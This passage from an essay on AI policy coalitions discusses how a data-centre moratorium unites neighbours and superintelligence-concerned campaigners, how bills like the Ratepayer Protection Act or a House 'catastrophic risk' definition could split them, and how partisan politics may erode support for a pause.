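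The speakers disagreed much more about remedies than about complaints. Sanders wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to end exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to send Chinese nationals in American laboratories home. Both could support a pause at home, but a treaty would need inspections and technical cooperation with the country Bannon wanted to cut off. The Blaze Media writer also expects to "quickly diverge" from Sanders on solutions, because he distrusts sweeping regulation.

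Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly divided over data centres, because construction unions get work from them. It suggests that these unions could still use their position to demand safety measures and job protection from AI companies.

### When something has to come first

A moratorium on data centres looks like an ideal incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Neighbours want less noise and lower electricity bills, and people who fear superintelligence want less computing power for training it. *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by campaigners in Common Dreams, argues for both a moratorium and a ban on superintelligence, and says more than 500 organisations have joined the call for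 a moratorium.

But the two groups would accept different compromises. A quiet data centre with its own power supply, or one in another state, might satisfy the neighbours, but neither would make a superintelligence less likely. A company or government could therefore try to split the coalition by offering one group what it wants.

Congress came close to doing this in September, when the House took up the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was presented as protection against higher energy costs. According to the campaigners, House Democrats overwhelmingly supported the bill, though the campaigners complain that it contained only non-binding suggestions. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, then called it a "fraud" and rallied Democrats to kill it. The coalition may have survived partly because the bill offered so little. A bill that actually lowered electricity costs would have been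 a better test of the coalition.

Supporters of a federal safety law face a more direct choice over what it should cover. Brad Carson, whose campaign group Public First Action has Anthropic's backing, says in Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* that they may have to compromise to win votes from both parties, including on whether a bill covers only existential risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots. If it covers only existential risks, parents who joined the coalition because of chatbots will have helped pass a law that doesn't address their concern.

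Legislators can also make this choice less openly, through how they define risk. One House bill would let the Commerce Department suspend models that pose an imminent "catastrophic" risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far below an existential catastrophe, so the bill would cover some present-day harms, such as a cyberattack that shut down hospitals, but not one teenager's suicide or a thousand unfair rejections by hiring software.

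Regulators must still decide how to divide enforcement under a law that covers both present harms and existential risk. Suppose the law requires audits of frontier models and hiring software, and funds 100 inspectors. A director who fears extinction might send 80 of them to a handful of AI companies, while one who cares most about discrimination might send 80 to the thousands of employers that use the software. Both directors could have campaigned for the law. The EU put both kinds of rule into one act, but postponed the rules for high-risk systems and not those for general-purpose models.

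An agreement is more likely to last if it settles these matters in advance, for example by giving each part of the law its own budget and deadline. The parties would then have some of the argument that an incompletely theorised agreement was supposed to postpone, but they can agree on how to divide the money without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

Party politics may threaten the coalition more than any of this. Bristow and colleagues warned in 2024 that partisan politics could take over the debate. The American Conservative's *For Progressives, Big Tech is Becoming the New Big Oil* now accuses "liberal elites" of taking over AI safety, and compares warnings about AI to the campaign against fossil fuels. Voters are less divided than that suggests. Common Dreams cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 per cent of Republicans and 85 per cent of Democrats opposed new data centres in their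 communities. But Carson predicts that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 will support "a pause of some kind". If a pause becomes a Democratic cause, Bannon's followers may stop supporting it, even if they trust the AI companies no more than they do now.
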